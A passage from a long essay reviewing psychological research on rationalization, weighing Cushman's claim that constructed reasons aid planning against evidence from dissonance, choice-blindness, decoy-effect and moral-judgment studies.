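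The person who protects her self-image and the person who learns from her own behaviour might therefore be using the same rule, but the first won't consider an unflattering explanation. This also fits the experiment with electric shocks, since people who are less sure of their own goodness have less need to blame the victim. In the case of meat, however, even the person who considers unflattering explanations makes a mistake. Taste and custom formed her habit of eating beef, and neither depends on how much cows suffer, so the habit is not evidence about their suffering.

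Another experiment is harder to explain as learning from one's own behaviour. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed 959 meat eaters pictures of a lamb and a cow. They told each participant that one animal, chosen at random, would move to another paddock to graze, and that the other would be slaughtered for supermarket meat. Participants then rated each animal's mental capacities, including pain, fear and planning, and gave lower ratings to the animal going to slaughter. The effect size was 0.30 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). It was 0.40 in the original experiment, which had only 66 participants and appeared in *Don't mind meat?* (2012).

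Where an animal is being sent is no evidence about its mind, and the participants had done nothing new that needed explaining. Only their discomfort at the thought of eating the animal had changed. The result fits Quilty-Dunn's account well, but it doesn't show that people were protecting their self-image in particular, since they might just have wanted to stop feeling sorry for a lamb.

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones would say that people get rid of such discomfort because conflicting thoughts make it hard to act. They accept something like Cushman's account for cases where people start with no strong attitude and can work one out from what they do. They think that when a person's strong attitudes conflict, rationalization protects the one the person is most committed to.

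Their account predicts that people who are more eager to pursue their goals will rationalize more, which Cushman's gives no particular reason to expect. They report that such people change their attitudes more to fit a recent commitment, and that experimentally increasing or reducing this eagerness affects how much people's attitudes change. This is evidence that motivation affects rationalization, but they claim that rationalization helps people act better, and a change of attitude doesn't show that anyone did.

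They also cite evidence that capuchin monkeys come to like a treat less after rejecting it, and that pigeons prefer signals they had to work harder for. This is a problem for Altay and Mercier, who argue that only humans rationalize and that Cushman's account can't explain this, since other animals also have habits and instincts and face complex decisions. A monkey that likes a rejected treat less isn't managing its reputation. Altay and Mercier could reply that a change in liking isn't a reason, and that only humans give reasons. That seems fair, but if changes in liking don't count as rationalization, many dissonance experiments on people may not count either.

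### Reasons that come before the act

All these accounts are more plausible when people find their reasons before they act. The third study in *Don't mind meat?* found that people denied animals' minds more when they expected to eat meat shortly, and that this denial made them feel less bad about eating it. Because they had not eaten yet, they had no finished action to learn from.

Eric Sievers describes a dieter who orders a salad and is offered bacon on it. The dieter tries out a few beliefs that would make bacon acceptable, settles on one, and says yes. Sievers thinks that people in this position half know what they are doing, so he calls the result a "quasi-belief". Jason D'Cruz describes a man who hides his growing credit-card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. If she threatens to leave, he may drop the excuse, which suggests that he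 never entirely believed it. D'Cruz worries more about people who do believe their excuses. Such a man might keep hiding the debt even when doing so was about to end his marriage.

Cushman's account could still be right even when the reason comes before the action, because the urge to act can come from the same habits and instincts as the action and carry the same information. But a reason that comes first can also affect whether the person acts. Ellis and Schwitzgebel suggest that someone who couldn't find a good enough excuse might not go ahead.

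A more honest explanation can therefore involve a more harmful rationalization. Suppose that next month Anna wants to miss lunch herself, and before phoning her mother she thinks that the truth would only hurt her mother. If she would have told the truth without that thought, it is part of why she lies, and her explanation is partly accurate when she mentions it later. The reason she gave for refusing her brother was false, but it did less harm, because the thought about her mother helps her tell a lie she would otherwise have avoided.

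Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak argue that even this account is too simple, because choices and reasons form together rather than in separate steps. In their theory, the considerations that bear on a decision support or oppose one another. As one option moves slightly ahead, the considerations in its favour come to seem stronger and the others weaker, until the choice looks obvious. Someone leaning towards a better-paid job may begin to feel that the long commute isn't so bad. Simon and Holyoak report such shifts in legal, moral and consumer decisions, mostly before people decide and mostly without their noticing.

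These shifts usually enlarge a small preference rather than reverse it, so they may do little damage to the choice, and they make the person more confident in it. But the job-seeker has learned nothing about the commute. If she bases a later decision on her new opinion of it, such as turning down a flat near the office, she will be relying on a belief she acquired only because it made an earlier decision easier.

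### What Cushman concedes

In his published reply, Cushman accepts much of this. Using terms from a commentary by Tomer Ullman, he now distinguishes *self-serving* rationalization, in which people reason their way to a favourable view of what they did, from *self-benefitting* rationalization, which is representational exchange. He grants that self-serving rationalization is the more typical example and leaves open whether it is also more common. He says that he perhaps should have called his article "Self-Reflection Is Useful".

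He distinguishes the two by their function but says the same mechanism might serve both. There could be two similar but separate mechanisms, like an umbrella and a parasol, or a single one, like a roof that keeps off both rain and sun. He doesn't know which. The case of the woman who ate beef suggests how one mechanism could do both jobs, depending on which explanations a person is willing to consider. If one mechanism does both, people can't simply switch off the self-serving use. D'Cruz asks whether someone who guards against flattering excuses would also lose some useful information, and the answer also depends on whether the mechanism is shared.

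Cushman also accepts that people rationalize before they act, so his revised theory has to explain how they decide whether to trust a habit or a reason.

One improvement that Cushman credits to the commentaries is the argument that the social benefits of representational exchange matter at least as much as the personal ones. Accepting this weakens his account less than it might seem to. He places Levy's idea about communication on the self-benefitting side, because information has to be worth having before it is worth passing on. Someone who loves peanuts may harm an allergic friend by recommending some cookies, but if he adds that he eats them for the peanuts, the friend knows to refuse. Cushman also counts coordination as self-benefitting, though people can coordinate around a shared mistake. He assigns benefits such as group cohesion mostly to the self-serving side. Rebekah Gelpi and her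 colleagues, for example, point out that sharing a community's beliefs brings a sense of belonging whether or not the beliefs are true.

The distinction between self-serving and self-benefitting rationalization weakens his position more. His original article presented rationalization in general as beneficial on average. He now claims that some rationalization has the function of improving reasoning, and he calls it a key question whether this kind actually happens. That is compatible with Altay and Mercier's claim that rationalizations *primarily* serve reputation. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how much rationalization serves each function, and the experiments they discuss can't settle it because none of them samples the reasons that people construct in ordinary life.

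Cushman answers the evidence about meat, and similar evidence about sexism and crime, by comparing rationalization to a chef's knife, which makes a fight worse but is useful for cooking. He suggests that people who rationalize their charitable acts may become more generous. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks rationalization is bad because people use it to excuse bad things, but it does little to answer Quilty-Dunn's complaint that people who eat beef end up with beliefs about cows that they have no grounds for.

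Dividing rationalization into two kinds also makes the thesis harder to test. If a constructed reason turns out to be false and flattering, Cushman can call it self-serving, and if it turns out to be true and useful, he can call it self-benefitting. To avoid this, he would need to say in advance which reasons to trust. His argument suggests two conditions: that the facts in question helped to shape the reaction, and that the person has no strong interest in one particular explanation. The beef eater meets neither condition, but the woman who recoils from a snake meets both, because her ancestors' encounters with snakes shaped the recoil and she loses nothing by admitting that she doesn't know why she jumped.

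His evolutionary claim could be wrong even if these conditions identify the right cases. Adina Roskies suggests that people may have evolved to explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires because they needed to understand one another, and that explaining oneself is a by-product. If so, rationalization didn't evolve to improve planning. That would matter to a theory of why people rationalize, but it would make little difference to Anna, who can learn from a reason whether or not people evolved to do so.

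Anna cares more about whether she was making an excuse. Refusing to lie meant a quarrel with her brother, so she had less to gain from a convenient story than he would if he decided that saying he was ill would spare their mother's feelings. But "I didn't want to lose her trust" makes Anna sound considerate, while "I just don't like lying" might have made her sound stubborn.

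## Whether people come to hold the reasons they construct

If Anna has forgotten her remark about their mother's trust by the evening, it can't improve her later decisions. So Cushman's argument depends on people coming to hold the reasons they construct. The confabulation reading doesn't, because a false explanation is still false if the speaker forgets it at once. Altay and Mercier expect people to live by the reasons they give, but mainly around those who heard them give those reasons. On Quilty-Dunn's account, people need to believe their excuses only while something threatens their self-image.

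Cushman treats adoption, in which people come to hold the reasons they construct, as the part of rationalization that is hardest to explain. It is easy to see why someone would tell a flattering story about what she did, but people also seem to believe such stories. He cites a study in which people thought a horse more likely to win after they had bet on it. Most research on adoption concerns preferences for things like appliances and holidays, and only a little concerns moral principles.

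### Liking what one chose

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household objects, let them choose between two they valued about equally, and then asked them to rate the objects again. They tended to rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Stafford puts the average change at about 0.9 points on an 8-point scale. Psychologists repeated this *free-choice* experiment for fifty years and generally took the results as proof that choosing something makes people like it more.

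Chen and Risen argue in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the experiment can give this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman would give Greece 4.4 and Thailand 3.6 on average if she rated them many times, but today she happens to give both a 4. She will probably choose Greece because she likes it slightly better, and she will probably rate it higher the next time for the same reason. It will look as if choosing Greece made her like it more, but the choice only revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed.

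To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students made this choice before the second ranking, and they then ranked the chosen and rejected prints 2.20 places further apart than they had the first time. The other half chose after the second ranking, and their prints had moved 1.75 places further apart before they knew they would have to choose. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

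Similar reasoning undermines a study of four-year-olds. The children chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected 50 per cent, so they concluded that rejecting the sticker had made it less attractive. But suppose a child has slight preferences that the ratings didn't pick up. If she chooses A over B, her order of preference is probably ABC, ACB or CAB, and she prefers C, the third sticker, to B in two of those three. So we should expect her to take B about a third of the time even if her preferences never change.

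Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof of their argument is incorrect as it stands. But the result with the art prints doesn't depend on the proof, and that result by itself makes the older studies unreliable. These include a study Cushman cites in which people's preferences appeared to change even though they couldn't remember what they had chosen.

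One way to avoid the problem is to prevent people's existing preferences from influencing the choice. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and that they should choose one by pressing a button. In fact, only nonsense symbols flashed. The screen then showed two destinations, with a star above the one the person had supposedly picked. People later rated the starred destinations slightly higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected ones stayed the same. In two other groups, a computer openly made the choice, and the ratings didn't change.

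The increase was tiny. Sharot and colleagues show it only on a graph, from which Stafford reads an average of about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, equivalent to each person raising one in fourteen of their chosen destinations by one point. Yet the test Sharot and colleagues report corresponds to a medium effect size of about 0.5. Each person's score averaged the changes for about 30 chosen destinations, which cancels out much of the random variation, so even a very small shift can show up consistently. The effect size measures that consistency and is a poor guide to how much anyone's opinion of a destination changed.

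The best summary of the corrected experiments is *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), which combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect size was 0.40, and there was no sign that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. This is good evidence that choosing changes preferences, but it doesn't show whether the changes are large enough to affect what people do.

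Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether earlier choices affect later ones, using lotteries that paid real money. One lottery gave a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. They got some people to choose such lotteries by offering an obviously worse alternative, such as the same prizes with a lower chance of the bigger one. They got others to reject the same lotteries by offering an obviously better alternative. Everyone then chose between each of these lotteries and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

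So merely having chosen something doesn't always make people more likely to choose it again. This result is consistent with Cushman's account, because people who take the lottery with the better odds know why they took it, so they have no need to construct a reason and nothing to learn from their choice. The people who thought they had chosen Greece had no such explanation. A lottery experiment in which people chose without knowing why would be a harder test of his account.

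Infants also seem to change their preferences after choosing. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants too young to talk. The result fits Cushman's view that even an infant who pulls back from a ledge can learn from having done so. But if people who can't state a reason show the effect, its appearance in adults is not evidence that they adopted a reason they had put into words. No one in the holiday experiment was asked for a reason either. It shows that people can come to want something slightly more because of what they think they did, which is only part of what Anna would have to do.

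### How long a changed preference lasts

In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between holiday destinations whose names they could see. Two and a half to three years later, the same people rated the destinations again. If they had originally rated two places equally and chosen one, they still rated it higher than they had before choosing.

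However, only nine of the people who had made their own choices came back, and the holidays were hypothetical. Nine people for whom a computer had first chosen also returned, and they eventually made their own choices. The places they picked had already risen in their ratings years earlier, as Chen and Risen would predict, but by less than in the group that chose for itself. The study suggests that part of the change is real and can last, but with so few people we can't say how much of it lasts.

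Sharot and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people overvalued what they had chosen, but did so less once they had tried it. Nobody in the holiday studies went to Greece, but a week there would probably have changed their view of it more than pressing a button in a laboratory did. Experience may also weaken constructed beliefs in general. Anna's belief that lies come out, for example, could fade if she kept hearing of lies that didn't.

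### Arguing for something one opposes

The other classic evidence comes from *induced compliance*, in which researchers get people to say something they don't believe and then see whether they come to believe it. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a very dull task and paid them to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the task more enjoyable than students paid $20 did. Stafford gives the difference as 1.40 points on an 11-point scale, with 20 students in each group.

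Festinger's explanation was that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie and $1 isn't, so the students paid $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that they had enjoyed the task. Inverse planning leads to the same prediction. A student who lied for $20 can explain the lie by the money and learns nothing about the task, but a student who lied for $1 needs another explanation, and having enjoyed the task would make sense of what he said.

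Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated one such experiment on a much larger scale, in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The original had ten students per group and found an implausibly large effect size of 2.40. The new study recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for its main analysis. Two groups wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees at their own university. The experimenter told one group to write the arguments and reminded the other that they were free to refuse. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other topics. The students rated how free they felt and how much they agreed with the policy, each from 1 to 9.

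| What students wrote | Felt free to refuse | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 |
| Arguments about other topics | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 |

(The "before" figures come from the roughly 70 per cent of students who had also answered an earlier survey.)

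Students who wrote in favour of the policy still opposed it, but a little less strongly (by about half a point) than students who wrote about something else. How free they felt made no difference. This is a problem for Festinger's successors, who expected students to change their minds only if they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Students who felt more conflicted while they wrote also agreed with the policy less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people change their minds to relieve discomfort.

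This result is also a problem for Cushman's account, which Vaidis and colleagues don't discuss. If students were learning from their own behaviour, those who felt free should have learned more, because the others could explain writing the arguments by the instruction to do so. A simpler explanation is that the students persuaded themselves. They spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and some of the reasons seemed fairly good. Defenders of Cushman might reply that politeness towards the experimenter is enough to explain the behaviour of both groups, so neither had much to learn. But then most of the older experiments wouldn't support his account either, because people in those had much the same reason to comply.

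Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones object that the students who received instructions still felt moderately free, so perhaps both groups felt responsible for what they had written. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that several earlier experiments reported the usual effect even though people in the less free group felt even freer than these students. They accept that one failed experiment doesn't refute dissonance theory. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments, most with fewer than 25 people in each group. Published effects from groups that small are likely to be exaggerated.

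The result supports adoption more strongly than it supports either theory of how adoption happens. It suggests that when people construct reasons for a position, even one they dislike, they come to favour it slightly more. For Anna, this would mean that finding a reason affects her more than her refusal does.

### Keeping an opinion one never had

The choice-blindness experiments can test this, because participants defend an answer they never gave. Researchers first followed up the version that used faces. When people later chose again between the same pairs, they more often picked the face they had originally rejected but had received as their choice. They also rated that face more attractive when they saw it alone.

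Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues did the same with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In the first of two experiments, 140 people stated their views on prominent issues, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers. Some participants only had to acknowledge each answer, while others also had to give arguments for it. According to a summary in 1cademy's *False Beliefs and Confabulation's Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes* (2021), the false answers strongly influenced people's stated views afterwards, even a week later, and the change was larger among those who had given arguments.

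That comparison is the most direct evidence that constructing reasons for a view contributes to adopting it. Everyone had the same chance to infer their views from a false record of their opinions, but people who also produced reasons moved further. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, a thesis covering several such experiments, Strandberg likewise concludes that confabulated reasoning plays an important part in the change. This fits the essay experiment, where people also seem to have persuaded themselves. However, 1cademy reports no relation between the length of people's explanations and how far their opinions moved, so the evidence doesn't show that longer or more elaborate arguments have more effect.

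The evidence has two limits. A week is long enough to show that people weren't just repeating what they had read a few minutes earlier, but it is a short time for a political opinion to last. The ratings also measure only people's positions, not whether they kept the reasons they had given. Someone might defend email surveillance by saying it prevents terrorism, and a week later still favour it slightly but have forgotten why. They would have adopted the verdict but not the reason, which is what Cushman expects to help them in new situations. To find out whether people keep a reason, researchers have to test whether those people apply it to a different case.

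### Carrying a principle to the next case

In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked people whether it was permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a larger number. The man had a name typical of white Americans in one version and a name typical of black Americans in the other. Politically liberal participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice, and to endorse the principle that saving more lives justifies it, when the man had the white-sounding name. Presumably few of them would have said that his race affected their answers.

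In a further study, people judged both versions in turn. Liberals again showed the bias in their first judgment, but then judged the second case the same way. Those who first approved of sacrificing the man with the white-sounding name tended to approve of sacrificing the other man too, although liberals who judged the other man's case first were less willing to approve. People therefore seem to have applied to the second man a principle they had endorsed partly because of the first man's name.

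This is closer to what Anna would have to do than any change in how much people like Greece. But the second case came immediately after the first, and participants could see that little besides the names had changed. Anyone who gave different answers would have looked racist, perhaps even to themselves. Altay and Mercier could say that people kept to the principle to protect their reputations, and Quilty-Dunn could say it was to protect their self-image. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have needed to wait a few weeks and then use a second case that didn't look like a test of the first.

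Even professional philosophers may take their moral principles from judgments they have just made. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair contrasted killing someone as a means of saving others with killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also changed whether the philosophers later endorsed the general principles that would explain such verdicts, such as the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

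Even experts appear to derive their principles from their latest verdicts, but this is weaker evidence for adoption than it may seem, because it also suggests that the principles don't last. Most moral philosophers have thought about such cases many times. If they had adopted a principle on one of those occasions and kept it, their answers should have been more stable, and the order of the questions should have mattered less. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affected philosophers' verdicts just as much when they reported expertise on the very issue, or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Encouraging them to reflect before answering didn't reduce the effect either. The philosophers readily constructed or endorsed a principle to fit their verdicts, but there is little sign that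 it guided their later verdicts.

### The size of the effect and a test that would settle it

People do seem to adopt the reasons they construct, but the measured changes are mostly small. Stafford calculates an average shift of about 11 per cent of the scale in Brehm's experiment and 13 per cent in Festinger and Carlsmith's. The same calculation gives about 5 per cent for the large essay experiment and 1 per cent for the holiday experiment. These studies measured different things, but the larger figures come from the older ones, which had small samples or a flawed design. The shifts in political opinion that Strandberg and colleagues produced may be an exception, and theirs is also the study in which some people had to argue for a position they believed they already held.

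Stafford grants that laboratory experiments may capture only a weak version of what happens in ordinary life. That is reasonable, since nobody has much at stake in a hypothetical holiday, while Anna may repeat her reason for years. Small changes could also add up if people rationalize often and the changes last and go in the same direction. But no study has followed the same person through many rationalizations, so researchers have no good estimate of how often people adopt the reasons they construct outside the laboratory.

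In another commentary on Cushman's article, Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann argue that people's earlier attitudes predict their later behaviour better than their earlier behaviour predicts their later attitudes. If so, people act on opinions they already hold more often than they form opinions from what they have done, which limits how much adoption can explain about where beliefs and desires come from in general. The objection is weaker in the cases that matter most to Cushman, where an instinct or a learned aversion produced the behaviour and the person had no relevant attitude beforehand. Neither the essay experiment nor the ones on political opinion tested such cases, because their participants already had views on tuition fees and surveillance.

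A better experiment would start by giving people an aversion whose origin the researchers know. In a trading game, for example, players who hid a defect from a buyer might usually lose money because the buyer found out, but the game would never show them why they had lost. Once players had learned to disclose defects, the researchers would ask a randomly chosen half to explain why they did so. A month later, everyone would play with new buyers who had heard none of these explanations, and in some rounds players would know that no buyer could discover the defect.

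Players who had only the aversion should keep disclosing defects in those rounds. Players who had explained their honesty by the risk of discovery, and adopted that reason, should start hiding them. A difference between the groups would show that people had adopted a reason and didn't just like honesty more. The researchers would also need a third group who read other players' explanations without writing their own, because a good argument might have the same effect whoever thought of it. If all three groups behaved alike after a month, Cushman would have to explain how constructed reasons could improve planning if people don't keep them long enough to use them.

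## Whether constructed reasons improve later decisions

Anna might keep her reason and use it a year later to decide whether to tell her mother that she has lost her job. On Cushman's account, people who do this should decide better on average than people who act on an aversion without thinking further about it. In their commentary on Cushman's article, Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle derive three predictions from this claim. Training people to rationalize should improve their planning, preventing them from rationalizing should impair it, and people who often rationalize their past actions should make better plans than people who rarely do.

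Researchers don't appear to have tested any of these directly, either before 2020 or since. One difficulty, which Saxe and Nettle themselves raise, is how to measure whether a plan is better. Asking whether people get what they want isn't enough, because rationalization can change what they want. Someone who fails to get a promotion and decides that she never wanted it has satisfied her desires without planning any better. A fair test has to fix the goal in advance, for example by paying people for results.

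Saxe and Nettle mention two findings that seem to fit the predictions. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients examine the thoughts behind their feelings and actions, reduces self-harm and improves problem solving. People who draw finer distinctions among their emotions also cope better with bad events. Cushman also cites the therapy to support his view. But therapists teach patients to check an explanation against the evidence and drop it if it fails, which is quite different from adopting whatever explanation makes an action look sensible. The therapy also has many other parts, so we can't attribute the benefit to this one. The finding about emotions is only a correlation.

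Other correlations point the opposite way. Saxe and Nettle note that people who keep going over their past actions tend to be depressed and anxious, and not especially good at planning. Other commentators report that people who rationalize gender bias in hiring show more of that bias, and that heavy rationalization is typical of several mental disorders. Cushman answers that excessive fear is typical of anxiety disorders, yet nobody concludes that people would be better off without fear. This is a fair reply, but the third prediction still has no evidence in its favour.

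### Reasons found before a choice

Controlled experiments have tested whether the reasons people find while still deciding are good guides to choice. This matters for Cushman's claim as well, although the experiments don't show how a reason for a past action affects later choices.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among products such as beers and cars. One beer cost $1.90 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 65, and another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Some students also saw a decoy, a third beer that cost $3.10 and had a rating of 75. The decoy gives no information about the other two beers, but it gives people an argument for the $2.80 beer, which has the same rating as the decoy and costs less. Other students saw a decoy that made the $1.90 beer look good in the same way.

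Half the students believed their choices were confidential. The others had to put their names on the questionnaire and expected the class to evaluate their choices and possibly ask for a justification. In the confidential group, 67 per cent chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured it and 57 per cent when the decoy favoured its rival. In the other group, the figures were 87 and 53 per cent. Across both beers and both cars, switching the decoy changed a product's share by an average of about 24 percentage points in the confidential group and about 41 in the other.

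In a later study, Simonson had students think aloud as they chose. One student, who had rated distance as far more important than variety in a supermarket, at first chose the nearest shop. The student then switched to the shop with the most variety after noticing that it was both closer and better stocked than a third shop. This comparison gave the student a reason that had nothing to do with their stated priorities.

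These results suggest that people who need a reason may settle for a poor one. However, having to justify a choice didn't reliably strengthen a second bias that Simonson studied, a preference for middle options. Explaining a choice to others may also have different effects from reflecting on it privately. In *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013) asked 242 students to choose a job for themselves or a candidate for a company. The option that the decoy favoured attracted 68 per cent of students who had no special instructions and 76 per cent of those who expected to explain their choice to others, a difference that could be due to chance. It attracted 41 per cent of students who were reminded that they might regret their choice.

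Connolly and colleagues think that people accept weaker reasons when they have to satisfy an audience than when they have to satisfy themselves. That would help Cushman, because Anna could distrust what she told her brother and still learn from thinking it over alone. But the evidence for their claim is now weaker, because Xiao (2021), in *Revisiting the decoy effect*, repeated an earlier, smaller experiment by Connolly and colleagues and found a much smaller decoy effect and too little evidence to conclude that thoughts of regret reduce it.

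Two older studies by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), summarized in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (2009), didn't depend on an audience. In the first, people who thought about why they liked or disliked various jams gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those of people who didn't. In the second, students who analysed their reactions to university courses remembered less of the important information and were less likely to sign up for highly rated courses than students who didn't.

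Agreement with experts may be a poor measure of how much someone will enjoy a jam, but the result about courses is harder to dismiss. Both results are awkward for Cushman. A person's reaction to jam should be informative because it comes from years of eating it, and on his account, working out reasons should add to that information. Instead, the reasons seem to have replaced the reaction, perhaps because people can easily describe only some of the features that matter to them. A constructed reason can therefore make a decision worse even when the reaction behind it was sound, if the person trusts the reason more.

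### Facts that follow the verdict

Moral reasons can also distort the beliefs that people use to plan. Stanford and colleagues cite two findings against Cushman. A moral argument about the death penalty changed people's beliefs about deterrence, and people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent was having an affair.

The result about deterrence shows that a moral argument can count twice in a decision. Suppose a voter values the crimes a law would prevent at +10 and the wrong it would do at −6. The total is +4, so she supports the law. An argument then persuades her that the wrong is worse, at −9. The total falls to +1, and she should still support the law. But if the same argument also makes her think the law would prevent less crime, and she lowers that value to +7, the total is −2 and she opposes it. The argument has then lowered the total twice, although it gave her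 no evidence about crime. The result doesn't show that people's beliefs became less accurate, since some of them may have moved towards the truth by luck.

The result about the child is clearer, because the circumstances were identical. At least one group must have been wrong about the danger, unless people took the affair as a sign that the parent was careless in other ways. Inverse planning could easily produce this mistake. Condemning the parent strongly would make sense if the child were in great danger, so someone who finds herself condemning the parent may infer that the danger was great. But she was reacting to the affair, which has no bearing on whether the child might run into the road. If she judges danger partly by how respectable the errand is, she may leave her own child alone too readily when she has to work.

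Stanford and colleagues accept that beliefs formed through rationalization may lead people to act in ways that benefit them, for instance by keeping them in line with their community's views. This would be a different benefit from the one Cushman claims for rationalization.

### One habit counted many times

Stanford and colleagues also make a theoretical objection that applies even when a habit is a good guide. A man walking his dog can go along the road or by the river. Habits and instincts draw him to the road, and he explains this by deciding he is afraid of the river path. The next day, his new fear adds to his old impulses, which remain. He is now more averse to the river than his fear alone can explain, so he concludes that the path must be more frightening than he thought. If he keeps doing this, he will end up terrified of a path he was at first only mildly inclined to avoid.

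Suppose that his habit pushes him away from the river with a strength of 2, and that each day he adopts a belief strong enough to explain the whole push. On the first day the push is 2, so his belief in the danger becomes 2. On the second day the habit and the belief together push with a strength of 4, so the belief becomes 4. On the third day it becomes 6. The belief keeps growing because the habit always adds another 2 to it, even though he has learned nothing new about the river since the first day.

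His belief stops growing if he allows for the habit. On the second day he could subtract the habit's 2 from the total of 4 and see that his existing belief explains the rest, so his belief would stay at 2. But the total push would stay at 4, twice what his experience supports, so he would still be counting the habit twice. If he also subtracted the habit on the first day, he would have nothing left to explain and would learn nothing from the habit. The woman who discounted her jump away from a snake had the same problem.

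The objection also depends on the mind adding the habit and the belief together. Cushman leaves open whether the mind lets one system decide or blends several. If it averages the habit and the belief, the push on the first day is 1, halfway between a habit of 2 and a belief of 0. The belief rises to 1, then 1.5, and approaches 2 without passing it.

| Day | Belief if habit and belief add up | Belief if he discounts the habit from day 2 | Belief if he averages them |
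|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1.88 |

With averaging, the total push also approaches 2, the same as the habit would have produced by itself. So the objection shows that repeated rationalization could exaggerate the information in a habit, but not that it must. Stanford and colleagues point out that exaggeration would do no harm if habits and instincts were always right, but people would then gain nothing by reasoning about such decisions.

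In his published reply, Cushman discusses their proposal about predictability but doesn't answer this objection. He comes closest when he suggests that the more trustworthy system should correct the other. If the man adjusts his belief to match his habit, rather than everything he does, he can stop when the two agree. But he would need to know how strongly the habit alone influences him, and the experiments on introspection give little reason to think that people can tell. The nurse who refused to lie to two patients had the same difficulty. She treated her refusals as separate evidence, although both came from one aversion.

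### Where a reaction has something to teach

Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg doubt that people's reactions are worth learning from in many of the most important decisions. They argue that learning from reward and punishment produces useful reactions only when feedback is frequent and circumstances don't change too fast. Driving to work meets this condition. Someone who moves from Boston to Brisbane will have some bad habits at first, but will get enough feedback to correct them. But people save for retirement once, and they find out how it went when it is too late to change. Choosing whom to marry is similar.

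Even a lot of feedback may not be enough if people explain it away. The Weinbergs give the example of an investor who remains confident that he can pick good stocks after years of failing to beat the market, and they cite their own father's returns over 40 years as evidence. They acknowledge that one bias may offset another. For example, fear of losses might restrain an overconfident investor, so that he does better than he would with only one of the two biases.

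Their example about pensions raises a more serious problem for the idea of a useful fiction. Suppose a young employee sees that her older colleagues save very little and unknowingly copies them. She tells herself she has plenty of time to save later. Her colleagues can afford to save little because they have generous pensions, but hers is much less generous. If she knew she was copying them, she could compare the two pensions and see her mistake, but the reason she constructed gives her nothing to compare.

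Even if many constructed reasons are useful fictions, a person who is wrong about what caused her action will find it hard to tell whether her own explanation is useful. She needs to know where her reaction came from to check whether it developed under conditions like the present ones. Cushman grants that habits, norms and instincts now go out of date faster than they used to. He hopes that people can adjust how much they trust each of them as they go, but to do so people also need some idea of which one is influencing them.

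Anna's aversion to lying only partly meets the Weinbergs' condition. Young children get quick feedback on their lies, but mainly on the ones adults notice, and adults probably detect a five-year-old's lies more often than a grown woman's. If Anna infers from her aversion that lies are usually discovered, she will probably overestimate her risk of being caught.

There is some evidence that training matters. *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), a Mind Hacks blog post, reports that giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings the way it distorts other people's, and attributes this to experts' intuitions and explicit reasoning already agreeing. But if they agree, experts have little to gain from turning one into the other. The people with the most to gain should be those who have had plenty of reliable feedback but have never worked out what it showed, such as Cushman's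 tennis player, who rushes to the net without knowing why it wins her points.

She would also need enough background knowledge to choose the right explanation. That explanation can improve only decisions where her habit would give the wrong answer or none. Even then, the gains have to exceed the losses. If a correct reason would earn her £100 and a wrong one would cost her £300, she needs to be right more than three times out of four. Mistakes about pensions do far more harm than mistakes about tennis, and people get much less practice at avoiding them.

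### An experiment that could show a benefit

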